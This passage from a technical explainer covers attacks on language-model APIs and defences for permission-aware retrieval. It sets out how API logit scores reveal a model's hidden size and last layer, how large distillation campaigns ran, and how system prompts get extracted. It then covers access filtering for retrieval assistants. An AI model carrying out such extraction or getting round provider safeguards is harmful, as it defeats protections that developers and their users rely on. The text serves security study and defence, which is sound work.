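A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has dimensions. LLaMA models, for instance, had 32,000 tokens and between 4,096 and 8,192 hidden dimensions. The 32,000 scores can't vary independently because they all depend on the same few thousand numbers.

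A toy model with five output words and two hidden dimensions makes the consequence visible. Suppose its last layer is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

and three prompts produce the hidden vectors $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(2,-1)$. The attacker sees neither of these, only the scores, which form one column per prompt:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\\3&4&1\\4&7&3\\-1&2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

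The third column is the second minus the first, and any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two columns. The number of independent columns, called the rank of the matrix, therefore stays at two, the hidden size, however many prompts the attacker sends. In general $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors, so the rank of $Q$ can't exceed the hidden size $h$. With enough varied prompts, it reaches $h$.

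Computers round their numbers, so real columns never combine this exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. For five of the six open models they tested, their estimate of the hidden size was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

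The scores also reveal most of what there is to know about the last layer itself. In the toy case, the first two columns of $Q$ are

$$WG,\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker has $WG$ but can't find $G$ by querying the model, because a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}g(p)$ would give exactly the same scores.

Commercial APIs didn't return complete score lists, but some returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token. They compared each token's log probability with the reference token's and corrected for the bias to get its relative score. At four tokens per query, a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries, but finding the hidden size $h$ requires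 scores for only slightly more than $h$ tokens.

OpenAI gave permission to test five of its models and confirmed that the sizes were right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
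| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the layer itself only from ada and babbage. They saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, gives a reason for that limit. In one small artificial network, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a lower matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would recover them. The inputs to that network used only 8 of its 64 dimensions, and the share of such weights in a real model may be quite different.

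After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in ways that blocked the attack or made it more expensive. A provider can forbid customers from using the bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still lets customers use each feature separately. Removing the bias would hurt developers who use it to keep answers within a fixed format. Adding random noise to the scores could make the answers worse, and it does little to conceal the model's hidden size. Khilar could still find the hidden size of a toy model when the noise was about as large as the scores, although the estimate of the layer's weights became much less accurate.

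### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without learning any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts $x_i$, keeps the useful answers $y_i$ and adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L=-\sum_i \log p_{\text{student}}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

A lower $L$ means the student is more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The student won't match everything the teacher can do, but it can learn particular skills from fairly few examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. After translation, these became 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

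AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in training another model.

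In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, took up the accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies already accused. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

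The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might account for some of this discrepancy, but the list can't be right as written. This error is a reason not to rely on the model-by-model details, but it doesn't refute the broader accusation, for which Anthropic says it has account records.

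China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that American companies also use it, and that some have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Chinese officials had taken a similar position in private talks in July. According to AsiaOne, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The US agencies and Anthropic also accept that distillation is legitimate, but they object to the fake accounts and the breach of terms, which the ministry's reply, as Xinhua reports it, doesn't address.

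The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counting exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped, since a few thousand well-chosen answers may improve a model more than millions of routine ones. Training the same model with and without the American models' answers would be a good test, but nobody has published one for these companies' leading models.

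### Making distillation harder

Per-account rate limits do little against someone with thousands of accounts. Uren reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That averages fewer than 26 exchanges per account per day, which many office workers would exceed. Some accounts were probably much busier, but a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also block a lot of ordinary work.

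Looking for patterns across accounts works better. Anthropic found accounts with synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing records between providers, since a campaign can spread its requests across several.

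Resellers make these patterns harder to see. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The logs that resellers sell are a harder problem because they contain real questions from students, programmers and office workers. These users weren't trying to extract a skill, so a search for suspicious prompts may find nothing. Uren doubts that any restriction short of an outright ban will stop the trade, and the economics he describes support this view.

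Providers can also make each answer less useful for training. Hiding token probabilities conceals how likely the model was to produce other tokens, but it deprives honest developers of a rough measure of the model's confidence. Many providers hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a student model can learn from it how to reach an answer. Google reported attempts in 2025 to uncover its models' reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around the restriction by having Claude write out a plausible line of reasoning for an answer it had already given.

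The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that providers could reduce the depth of reasoning or vary the style without telling the customer. A distiller who knew about the change could switch accounts. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

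Silently giving worse answers to suspected distillers could harm many honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so more than four in five of the customers getting worse answers would be honest. Silently worsening answers is hard to justify unless the detector is far more accurate than that. Asking flagged customers for more proof of identity gives the honest ones a chance to clear themselves.

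### System prompts are not secret

Customers can also extract the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, which tell the model what the application is for and how to answer. These instructions must be in the model's input for it to follow them, and it can repeat, summarise or translate anything in its input. Telling the model to keep them confidential doesn't reliably prevent this. An output filter can block an exact copy but may miss a translation or a paraphrase.

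In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine. Anthropic now publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps.

A developer should therefore assume that every user will read the system prompt. If the manufacturer's prompt contains a database password, a curious employee may get it. If the prompt tells the assistant not to discuss closing the northern sales office, anyone who extracts it learns about the closure. Even without seeing the prompt, a sales employee might guess that something was happening at the northern office if the assistant refused to discuss it but talked freely about the southern one.

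Application code, rather than the prompt, should enforce access rules. If the prompt restricts discount limits to managers, a sales employee can claim to be a manager, and the model has no reliable way to check. The code should take the employee's role from the sign-in record and use it to decide which data to put in the context. Passwords and keys belong on the server, where the code can use them without showing them to the model.

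## Checking a user's permissions when documents are retrieved

Application code can read the employee's role from the sign-in record, but it must then use that role to limit the search to permitted chunks. The restructuring plan's access control list applies to the original file on a server. The assistant searches a vector database that holds copies of the file's text, and the list has no effect there unless someone copies it too.

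### From the access list to the query

Suppose the list names two groups, the board and the project team. Indexing software reads the plan and stores both group names with the text in the search index. Azure AI Search, a commercial search service, can do this automatically for files in some Microsoft storage products. For other sources, developers must supply the permissions themselves, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*.

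The software also splits the plan into chunks, and each chunk needs its own copy of the permissions. Developers can easily miss this step. Microsoft warns that its sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", don't filter individual chunks unless the developer configures the service to copy the label to each one.

A retrieval system should treat a chunk with no permissions attached as unreadable, but some treat it as public. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of treating such chunks as public in *Protection Is Not One Event*. Their filter blocked forbidden documents as long as every document had a permission label. When 12.5% of the labels were missing, models copied protected text word for word in 9.4–12.5% of cases.

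Access lists should name groups where possible. If someone leaves the project team, an administrator changes one group membership and, according to Microsoft, nobody has to reindex the documents. Groups also keep the lists short, which matters because Azure AI Search may not enforce entries beyond 32 per file from one of Microsoft's storage products, or beyond 1,000 from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system.

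When the sales employee asks a question, the application sends the search service a token that proves who is asking. The service looks up the employee's groups, including any groups that contain those groups. If $u$ is the user, $G(u)$ the user's groups and $A(c)$ the access list stored with chunk $c$, the service may return the chunk only when

$$(\{u\}\cup G(u))\cap A(c)\neq\varnothing.$$

The search returns a chunk only if its list contains the user or at least one of the user's groups. The sales employee belongs to "all staff" and "sales north", and the plan's list contains neither, so the search leaves out all of the plan's chunks. Some developers write the group lookup themselves. Microsoft describes this as building a second security system that works until a role changes or someone adds a group.

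The service needs a sensible way to handle a failed lookup. Azure AI Search returns an error if it can't evaluate the permissions, and only public documents if the application doesn't send the user's token. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document to an application that had a valid service key, even without a user token. Microsoft changed this in November 2025. Administrators can still make the service ignore permissions while they investigate a problem, so the company should give that right to very few people.

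### The user's credentials or a shared account

That older behaviour was dangerous because many assistants search through a shared service account, which can make them confused deputies. The application has to filter the results for each person, and if a programmer forgets the filter, nothing else protects the plan. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested systems shared by several tenants, meaning separate customers or departments, and found that 98–100% of probes returned another tenant's data when retrieval had no permission check.

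The alternative is identity propagation, in which the application passes the user's identity along with each request and the search service applies that user's permissions. Instead of handing over the original sign-in token, the application can trade it for a new one using the OAuth token exchange standard, which Okta's *Agentic RAG architecture* recommends where systems support it. The new token can name the sales employee, work only with the search service, expire soon and allow only reading. A fault in the assistant can then still expose what this employee may read, but not the plan.

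Identity propagation requires every system along the way to accept the user's token, and older document stores often don't. It also doesn't suit a job that runs overnight with no user signed in. Such a job needs its own account, with access only to the documents it processes.

The choice matters more with agents, because the model decides when to search and writes the query. If the search tool has a field for the user's department, the model could enter "board" by mistake or because someone manipulated it. The tool should therefore accept only the search text from the model, and the server should add the identity from the employee's session. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) applies this design to a commercial property-management database, removing the tenant field from the model's control so that the credential alone determines which tenants' records the agent can reach. Similarly, in AuthZed's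 *Building Agentic RAG with SpiceDB, LangChain & Weaviate*, the agent decides whether to search again after a refusal but cannot skip the permission check.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents check that they are allowed to read a record before opening it. On twelve tasks that depended on an access rule, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest current models, passed 86.1% unaided and 100% with a general checklist. The checklist is worth adding, but twelve tasks are too few to show that it always works. A server that refuses unauthorized requests doesn't depend on the agent remembering to check.

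Questions about a database need more checks than questions about documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes three permissions: seeing a particular customer, using a business area's data, and seeing individual fields, such as a bank account number. The software should check all three before it runs the query. If the employee asks what "Keller" owes and several customers have that name, the software should also check permissions before asking which one they mean, since the list of choices could reveal a confidential customer.

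### Pre-filtering, post-filtering and separate indexes

There are three common ways to apply the permissions to a vector search. In simplified form, with $k$ the number of chunks the model needs:

```
PRE-FILTERING
  allowed = chunks that the user may read
  return the k chunks in allowed closest to the question

POST-FILTERING
  candidates = the m closest chunks in the whole index
  permitted  = candidates that the user may read
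  return the first k chunks in permitted

SEPARATE INDEXES
  for each index that the user may search:
      add its k closest chunks to results
  return the k closest chunks in results
```

Pre-filtering can use the access lists stored with the chunks, or it can get the identifiers of the documents the user may read from a separate authorisation service and pass them to the search. The second approach works best when the user can read relatively few documents, because every query has to include the identifiers. It also avoids waiting for the index to be updated when a permission changes. In *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC*, Maheshwar demonstrates this with an invented employee, Kim, who asks about paid holidays. The assistant answers from a document Kim may read. After Maheshwar deletes that permission and looks up Kim's documents again, the same question gets no answer,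 although the document is still in the index.

Post-filtering is the easiest method to add to an existing search, but forbidden chunks leave the database before the check runs. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which this method exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. A working filter would still remove that text before the model read it, so the figure is best read as how often a faulty filter would matter. If an outside company runs the reranker, the check also has to come before reranking, or that company will receive the forbidden text.

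Some access rules are too complicated for a search index to apply. ServiceNow's *Content security in AI Search* describes a business search engine that keeps post-filtering as a slower fallback because its faster method can't handle rules written as scripts.

The manufacturer could keep separate indexes for the board's documents, HR's documents and general material. A search of the general index can't return the restructuring plan because the plan isn't in it. Overlapping access complicates this, because a document that three departments may read needs either three copies or an index of its own, and an employee who belongs to several groups has to search several indexes. Embeddings are small, so extra copies take little storage, but keeping them all up to date is harder. Some databases can avoid the duplication. DigitalOcean's *How to Create a Vector Index* shows how to build a small index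 over one tenant's rows in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, while all the text stays in a shared table.

| Method | Leakage | Speed | Storage | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | None if the permissions are right and every query applies them | Can slow down when the user may read few chunks | One index, with permissions on each chunk | Good if the index handles filters well |
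| Post-filtering | Forbidden chunks leave the database, and one faulty check can pass them to the model | Fast search, followed by a check on each candidate | One index | Poor for users who may read little |
| Separate indexes | None between indexes unless the application opens the wrong one | Fast for one index, slower for many | More copies as groups overlap | Good within an index, with some work to merge results |

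Speed is a weak reason to choose a less secure method. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared a single filtered database query with a vector search followed by a lookup in a separate table. On 50,000 documents, the typical time for a search limited to one tenant and category fell from 1.77 to 0.46 milliseconds. With a date filter, it fell from 9.63 to 0.75 milliseconds. Both designs were simulated in PostgreSQL, so a specialised vector database might perform differently. A language model usually takes seconds to write its answer, so users would not notice a difference of nine milliseconds.

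*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining the methods, with a post-filter behind the pre-filter and a separate index for the most sensitive material. The manufacturer could put the restructuring plan and other board papers in their own index, pre-filter everything else, and check current permissions again before any chunk reaches the model. A cache of earlier answers needs the same protection. Otherwise a director could ask about the northern region and the sales employee could later get the stored answer.

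### When post-filtering leaves nothing to answer from

Post-filtering can also fail by returning too little. Suppose an employee may read 5% of the chunks and relevance has nothing to do with permission. Of the ten closest chunks, the employee may read

$$10\times0.05=0.5$$

on average. The probability that all ten are forbidden is

$$(1-0.05)^{10}\approx0.60.$$

The assistant would therefore have no permitted chunks to use for three questions out of five, even if many ranked slightly lower in the list. To get ten permitted chunks on average, it has to fetch $10/0.05=200$ candidates. Even then, it would get fewer than ten about 45% of the time, and it would need roughly 310 candidates for a 95% chance of getting at least ten.

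OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide from an open-source project for managing permissions, advises fetching two to three times as many candidates as needed. That is enough if users are allowed to read a third to a half of what the search returns. For the employee with access to 5%, thirty candidates would contain 1.5 permitted chunks on average, and none 21% of the time.

In practice, permission and relevance are rarely independent. Sales staff mostly ask about sales, and they may read most of the sales documents, so post-filtering usually works better for them than one would expect from the 5%. But for the question about the northern region, chunks of the restructuring plan could fill all ten places.

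Chunks from the same document also tend to appear together, and they share an access list. In the extreme case, all ten results always come from one document. The employee would still get 0.5 permitted chunks on average, but would get all ten 5% of the time and none the other 95%. The average can therefore stay the same while the assistant becomes much less useful.

Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, measured how much forbidden documents crowd out permitted ones in search results. They divided 3,600 medical documents equally among nine access policies. An unfiltered search returned 28% of the relevant documents each user was allowed to read in its top ten, while a search pre-filtered to permitted documents returned 44%. Removing the forbidden documents from the unfiltered top ten wouldn't have raised the 28%.

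Fetching more candidates can close the gap completely in an easy test. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found that post-filtering recovered exactly as much permitted material as checking permissions first. But the post-filter could look at 20 items, and each test history contained only eight distractors, so the distractors could never fill the list. A company with 100,000 chunks may have enough distractors to fill it.

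A safer post-filter keeps fetching candidates until it has enough permitted chunks or reaches a limit. If it finds none, the assistant should give the same reply it would give if no relevant document existed. A message such as "you don't have access to the matching documents" would reveal to the sales employee that matching documents exist.

### Why filters disrupt approximate search

Pre-filtering avoids this shortage in principle, but the way vector databases search can cause it again. Comparing a question with every stored embedding gives exact results but takes too long for very large collections. Most vector databases therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only a small part of the collection and sometimes misses a close match.

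The most common method, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to some of its nearest neighbours. The search starts at one embedding, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, and repeats, keeping a list of the best candidates. The search works because the links usually provide a path from almost any embedding to those closest to the question.

A filter can interfere with this in two ways. If the database searches first and filters the candidates afterwards, it returns too few results, as described above. pgvector, the extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, does this by default. According to documentation republished by pgEdge, it keeps 40 candidates by default, so a filter that matches 10% of rows leaves about four. The employee with access to 5% would get about two. The developer's ordinary database condition looks like pre-filtering and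 keeps forbidden chunks from leaving the database, but the search results are as poor as with post-filtering.

If the database instead ignores forbidden chunks while it follows the links, the search can reach a dead end and miss permitted chunks that match the query better. Suppose each chunk has links to 16 others and the employee may read 5% of them, again independently. A chunk then has 0.8 permitted neighbours on average, and 44% of chunks have none.

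Databases deal with this in several ways:

- They can pass through forbidden chunks without returning them. Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* says that its pre-filter mode applies the filter while following the links and finds more of the right results than the alternatives, but may have to visit more of the network. Its post-filter mode can miss permitted results when the filter is strict.
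- They can keep searching. pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* describes an option, available since pgvector 0.8.0, that examines more of the index until it has enough matching rows or reaches a limit.
- They can compare the question with every permitted chunk. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, chooses between approximate and exact search partly by looking at how many documents pass the filter.

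*Making HNSW actually work with WHERE clauses*, a developer's blog post, suggests normal HNSW followed by a filter when more than about 60% of rows match, and exact search when fewer than about 1% do. In between, it recommends also looking at the neighbours of forbidden neighbours. However, the number of permitted chunks matters as much as their share. An employee who may read 5% of the manufacturer's 100,000 chunks has 5,000 to search. With 256 numbers in each embedding, an exact search needs about 1.3 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a few milliseconds. For a collection of this size, the manufacturer can use exact search for anyone with narrow access.

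### Two ways to write the rule

The search still needs a rule that determines which chunks count as permitted. Relationship-based policies suit documents that inherit access from a folder or a team. This one follows the example in OpenFGA's guide, with teams added:

```
model
  schema 1.1

type user

type team
  relations
    define member: [user]

type folder
  relations
    define viewer: [user, team#member]

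type document
  relations
    define folder: [folder]
    define viewer: [user, team#member] or viewer from folder
```

The last line lets a person read a document if they have direct access, belong to a team that has access, or may view the folder that contains it. The manufacturer then records that the project team may view the "restructuring" folder and that the plan is in that folder. When the sales employee searches, OpenFGA finds no direct permission, so it follows the links from the plan to the folder and from the folder to the team. It refuses access because the employee isn't a member of the team. If the employee joined the team, the manufacturer would need to add only one record to give them access to every document in the folder.

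A search-engine filter is simpler. In the pattern from Microsoft's *Security filters for trimming results in Azure AI Search*, each document has a field called `group_ids`, and the application adds a condition to the query:

```
group_ids/any(g: search.in(g, 'all-staff, sales-north'))
```

The search returns a document if at least one of its groups appears in the quoted list. Microsoft advises against writing a long chain of separate comparisons, which can slow a query by many seconds when there are hundreds or thousands of groups. It also advises hiding the `group_ids` field from search results.

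This filter only compares text. The search engine doesn't verify that the employee belongs to "sales-north", and it would also accept "board". Trusted server code therefore has to build the list from the sign-in record. If the model or the user's question could alter the filter, the employee could gain access to the plan by adding one word.

### Fixed rules and a language model's judgement

Both rules always give the same answer for the same user, document and stored permissions. Some researchers have tried asking a language model to decide instead. This could let companies describe roles in plain language and avoid labelling every document by hand.

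*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 389 questions about spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. A wizard, for example, may ask about wizard spells but not healing spells. In 261 cases, the correct response was to refuse. A language model checked each question and each answer against a description of the user's role. The best of four small models made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a fixed filter used with the same model.

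Those percentages understate the difference in security. The published error rates imply that the language model let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden requests, while the fixed filter let through about five. The test was also harder for the fixed filter than it would be in most companies, because models can answer questions about the rules of *Dungeons & Dragons* without retrieving any documents. Lorenzo and colleagues attribute the filter's errors to searches that missed the right document and to answers the model gave from its training.

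*A Database-Independent LLM Framework for Real-Time Authorization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Yesil, Gultekin and colleagues, describes a system that works out a user's organisation from their email address. A larger language model then compares that organisation with the owner and confidentiality marking of each project poster. The system was 93% accurate on 167 posters from six Belgian organisations, which means it made about 12 wrong decisions. At the manufacturer, the directors and sales staff have the same email domain, so the domain couldn't be used to give them different permissions.

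Both projects used models that are now old, and a current model would probably score higher. But even an accurate model can be influenced by the wording of the question or document it reads. The permission check that Thornton and colleagues built for their invented clinic never reads the request, so clever wording can't change its decision. A model could still be useful as an extra check that can refuse access but never grant it.

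### Measuring leaks, and what zero leaks can prove

Nouyep and colleagues use two rates to measure whether a search respects permissions. The query violation rate is the share of queries that return at least one forbidden chunk. The unauthorised chunk rate is the share of all returned chunks that are forbidden. If query $i$ returns $n_i$ chunks, of which $b_i$ are forbidden, then over $N$ queries

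$$\text{QVR}=\frac{\#\{i: b_i>0\}}{N},\qquad \text{UCR}=\frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

If one query in a thousand returns a single forbidden chunk among its ten results, the query violation rate is 0.1% and the unauthorised chunk rate is 0.01%. The query violation rate is usually more useful to a company, because one chunk of the restructuring plan can be enough to reveal the closure. The chunk rate measures how much of the retrieved text is forbidden. A search that returns nothing scores perfectly on both, so they are only useful alongside a measure of search quality.

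In the medical collection with nine equally large policies, the unfiltered search had a query violation rate of 100% and an unauthorised chunk rate of about 86%, close to the 89% expected from picking documents at random. Ranking by relevance therefore did almost nothing to keep out unauthorised chunks. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* found forbidden items in 82% of 100,000 contexts built by unfiltered retrieval, and in none of the 200,000 contexts built by its two permission-checking designs.

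Budigi and Sirigiri compared two ways of keeping tenants apart. Two of 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked another tenant's data when application code did the filtering, and none did when PostgreSQL filtered the rows itself. This is a small difference. If both systems leaked equally often, two leaks would both come from the same system about half the time. The leaks also came from simulated programming errors, so the 0.2% depends on which errors the researchers chose and doesn't show how often real applications leak.

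Zero leaks in 1,000 queries doesn't prove that the true rate is zero either. If each query has probability $p$ of leaking, the chance of seeing no leaks is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.003.$$

The test therefore rules out leakage rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but provides little evidence about lower rates. If the manufacturer's staff asked 20,000 questions a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 60 leaks a day. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million queries without a leak. Even that result would apply only to questions like those in the test, and an attacker would look for different ones.

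The assurance has to come from how the system enforces the rule. The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print contains the tenant and the permitted users as ordinary conditions after the word `WHERE`. They argue that nobody can forget the filter because the database applies it, but a developer who writes a new query can leave those conditions out. pg_trickle, a PostgreSQL extension whose documentation covers this problem, recommends row-level security, which attaches the rule to the table. The database then applies it to every query, including one whose author has never heard of it:

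```
ALTER TABLE chunks ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY may_read ON chunks FOR SELECT
USING (allowed_groups &&
       string_to_array(current_setting('app.groups'), ','));
```

The symbol `&&` means that the two lists share at least one group. If the sales employee's groups are "all-staff,sales-north", a request for the entire table returns only the rows those groups may read. Google's *The Private Vault* uses the same feature for an HR chatbot, so an employee who asks about salaries sees their own and a manager sees the team's.

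Row-level security can still fail if the developer sets it up badly. In PostgreSQL, administrators with full rights bypass these policies, and a table's owner normally does too, so the assistant must connect through an account that is neither. The application must also set `app.groups` for each request, because applications often reuse database connections, and a connection still set to a director's groups would give the next user the director's access. An agent that can write its own database commands could change the setting, so either each user needs a separate database login or the agent needs a tool that accepts only search text.

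Developers can test for these mistakes by making them deliberately, which is more efficient than running millions of ordinary questions. They can remove the token, reuse a director's connection, leave a chunk unlabelled or delete part of the filter, then confirm that the search refuses access or a test fails. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* reports a similar exercise on an earlier version of its software, in which tests caught 71 deliberately introduced faults. The paper also proves that its design excludes forbidden items, so the tests could be used to find places where the code departed from the design.

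## Why valid permissions can still expose too much

A permission check can only be as strict as the access lists it uses. If the project leader saves a draft of the restructuring plan on a team site that the whole company can open, the sales employee has a valid right to read it, and pre-filtering will correctly let it through. Giving more people access to a document than its owner intended is called oversharing.

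### Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view, but that often includes far more than anyone intended, as John explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026). Companies have public links, sites that everyone can open, and groups whose access nobody has reviewed for years.

Badly protected files used to stay obscure because finding them took effort. An employee skimming one passage every ten seconds would need 278 hours, or about seven working weeks, to get through the manufacturer's 100,000 passages. The assistant searches them all in under a second, and even an innocent question about the northern region can expose something sensitive.

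John's article, which Fortune published on December 3, 2026, opens with a comedy video in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals. Copilot draws on a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and tells her that her job ends in February. The scene is invented, but Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases of AI agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had it. Zenity sells monitoring for such agents, so his remark is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Microsoft has less reason to exaggerate, and calls oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

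Some companies have delayed or cancelled Copilot for this reason. In a July 2026 survey of security leaders, two-thirds of organisations had done so over fears for confidential data, as Palmer reported in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (2026). But only 73% of those organisations, or about half of all respondents, cited the exposure of internal information. The survey comes from CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365 and benefits from such worries. Palmer doesn't report how many people responded or how CoreView chose them, so the percentages may not apply to companies in general.

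Microsoft publishes steps for cleaning up overshared files. During the clean-up, administrators can turn on Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a whole SharePoint site from Copilot. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends it for sites with confidential material. The setting doesn't change who can open the files, so the sales employee could still find the plan by browsing. It also makes Copilot less useful to the project team. Someone still has to correct the access list to fix the oversharing.

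### Sensitivity labels and the February 2026 error

A sensitivity label, such as "Public" or "Confidential", describes a file's content and stays with the file when someone moves it, unlike an access control list. A label often has no effect until software applies a rule to it, although Microsoft's labels can encrypt a file and limit who may open it.

One such rule, part of Microsoft's data loss prevention tools, keeps Copilot from processing any email, Office file or PDF labeled "Confidential". The rule applies to everyone, so if the overshared draft had that label, neither the sales employee nor a director authorized to read it could get a summary from Copilot, though both could still open the draft by hand.

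This rule failed in early 2026. Customers first reported the problem on January 21, and on February 3 Microsoft blamed a code error that let Copilot Chat use confidential emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by February 10, and Microsoft expected to finish rolling it out by February 24. Copilot had 15 million paid seats at the time, according to Office365ITPros, but the error affected only customers who had set up the rule.

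The access lists still worked. Drafts and sent messages belong to the signed-in user, so Copilot was mostly summarising text they could already read. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot presumably saw entire threads, including other people's messages. The greater danger was that employees might paste the summaries into new, unlabelled documents and then share those.

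Even when the rule works, its refusals can reveal that a document exists, as a badly designed post-filter can. Office365ITPros sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and, after the fix, asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The person asking had written the email, so they learned nothing new.

Office365ITPros also questions Microsoft's testing, since Sent Items is an obvious folder to check. Customers can run this check themselves by keeping a labelled test message in every folder and regularly asking Copilot to summarise it.

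### Permissions that changed after indexing

The copies of access lists in a search index can be out of date. Suppose the index updates at midnight and the project leader removes "all staff" from the plan's list at nine in the morning. For the next 15 hours, the sales employee can't open the plan but can still get its contents from the assistant. With one update a day and changes at random times, the average delay is 12 hours. If an update fails halfway through a large folder, some chunks may keep their old permissions for much longer.

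An index can also expose a document by applying correct changes in the wrong order. The manufacturer might remove the sales team from a folder and then put the plan in it. If the index picks up the plan before the new folder permissions, the sales team can read the plan. "Zanzibar: Google's Consistent, Global Authorization System" (2019) calls this the "new enemy" problem. Each version of a document carries a time marker, and Zanzibar checks access against permissions at least as recent as that marker.

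The manufacturer can get most of this protection by checking current permissions in the source system before any chunk reaches the model. With ten chunks per question, this adds at most ten checks. If the source system is too slow for that, the index should at least apply removed permissions immediately. New permissions can wait until midnight, since at worst someone waits a day for a document.

### Graph searches that go around the filter

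Some assistants add a knowledge graph to the vector search. The graph links each passage to the people, companies and projects it mentions, which helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents. The search finds relevant passages, looks up the names in them, and follows the links to other passages that mention the same names.

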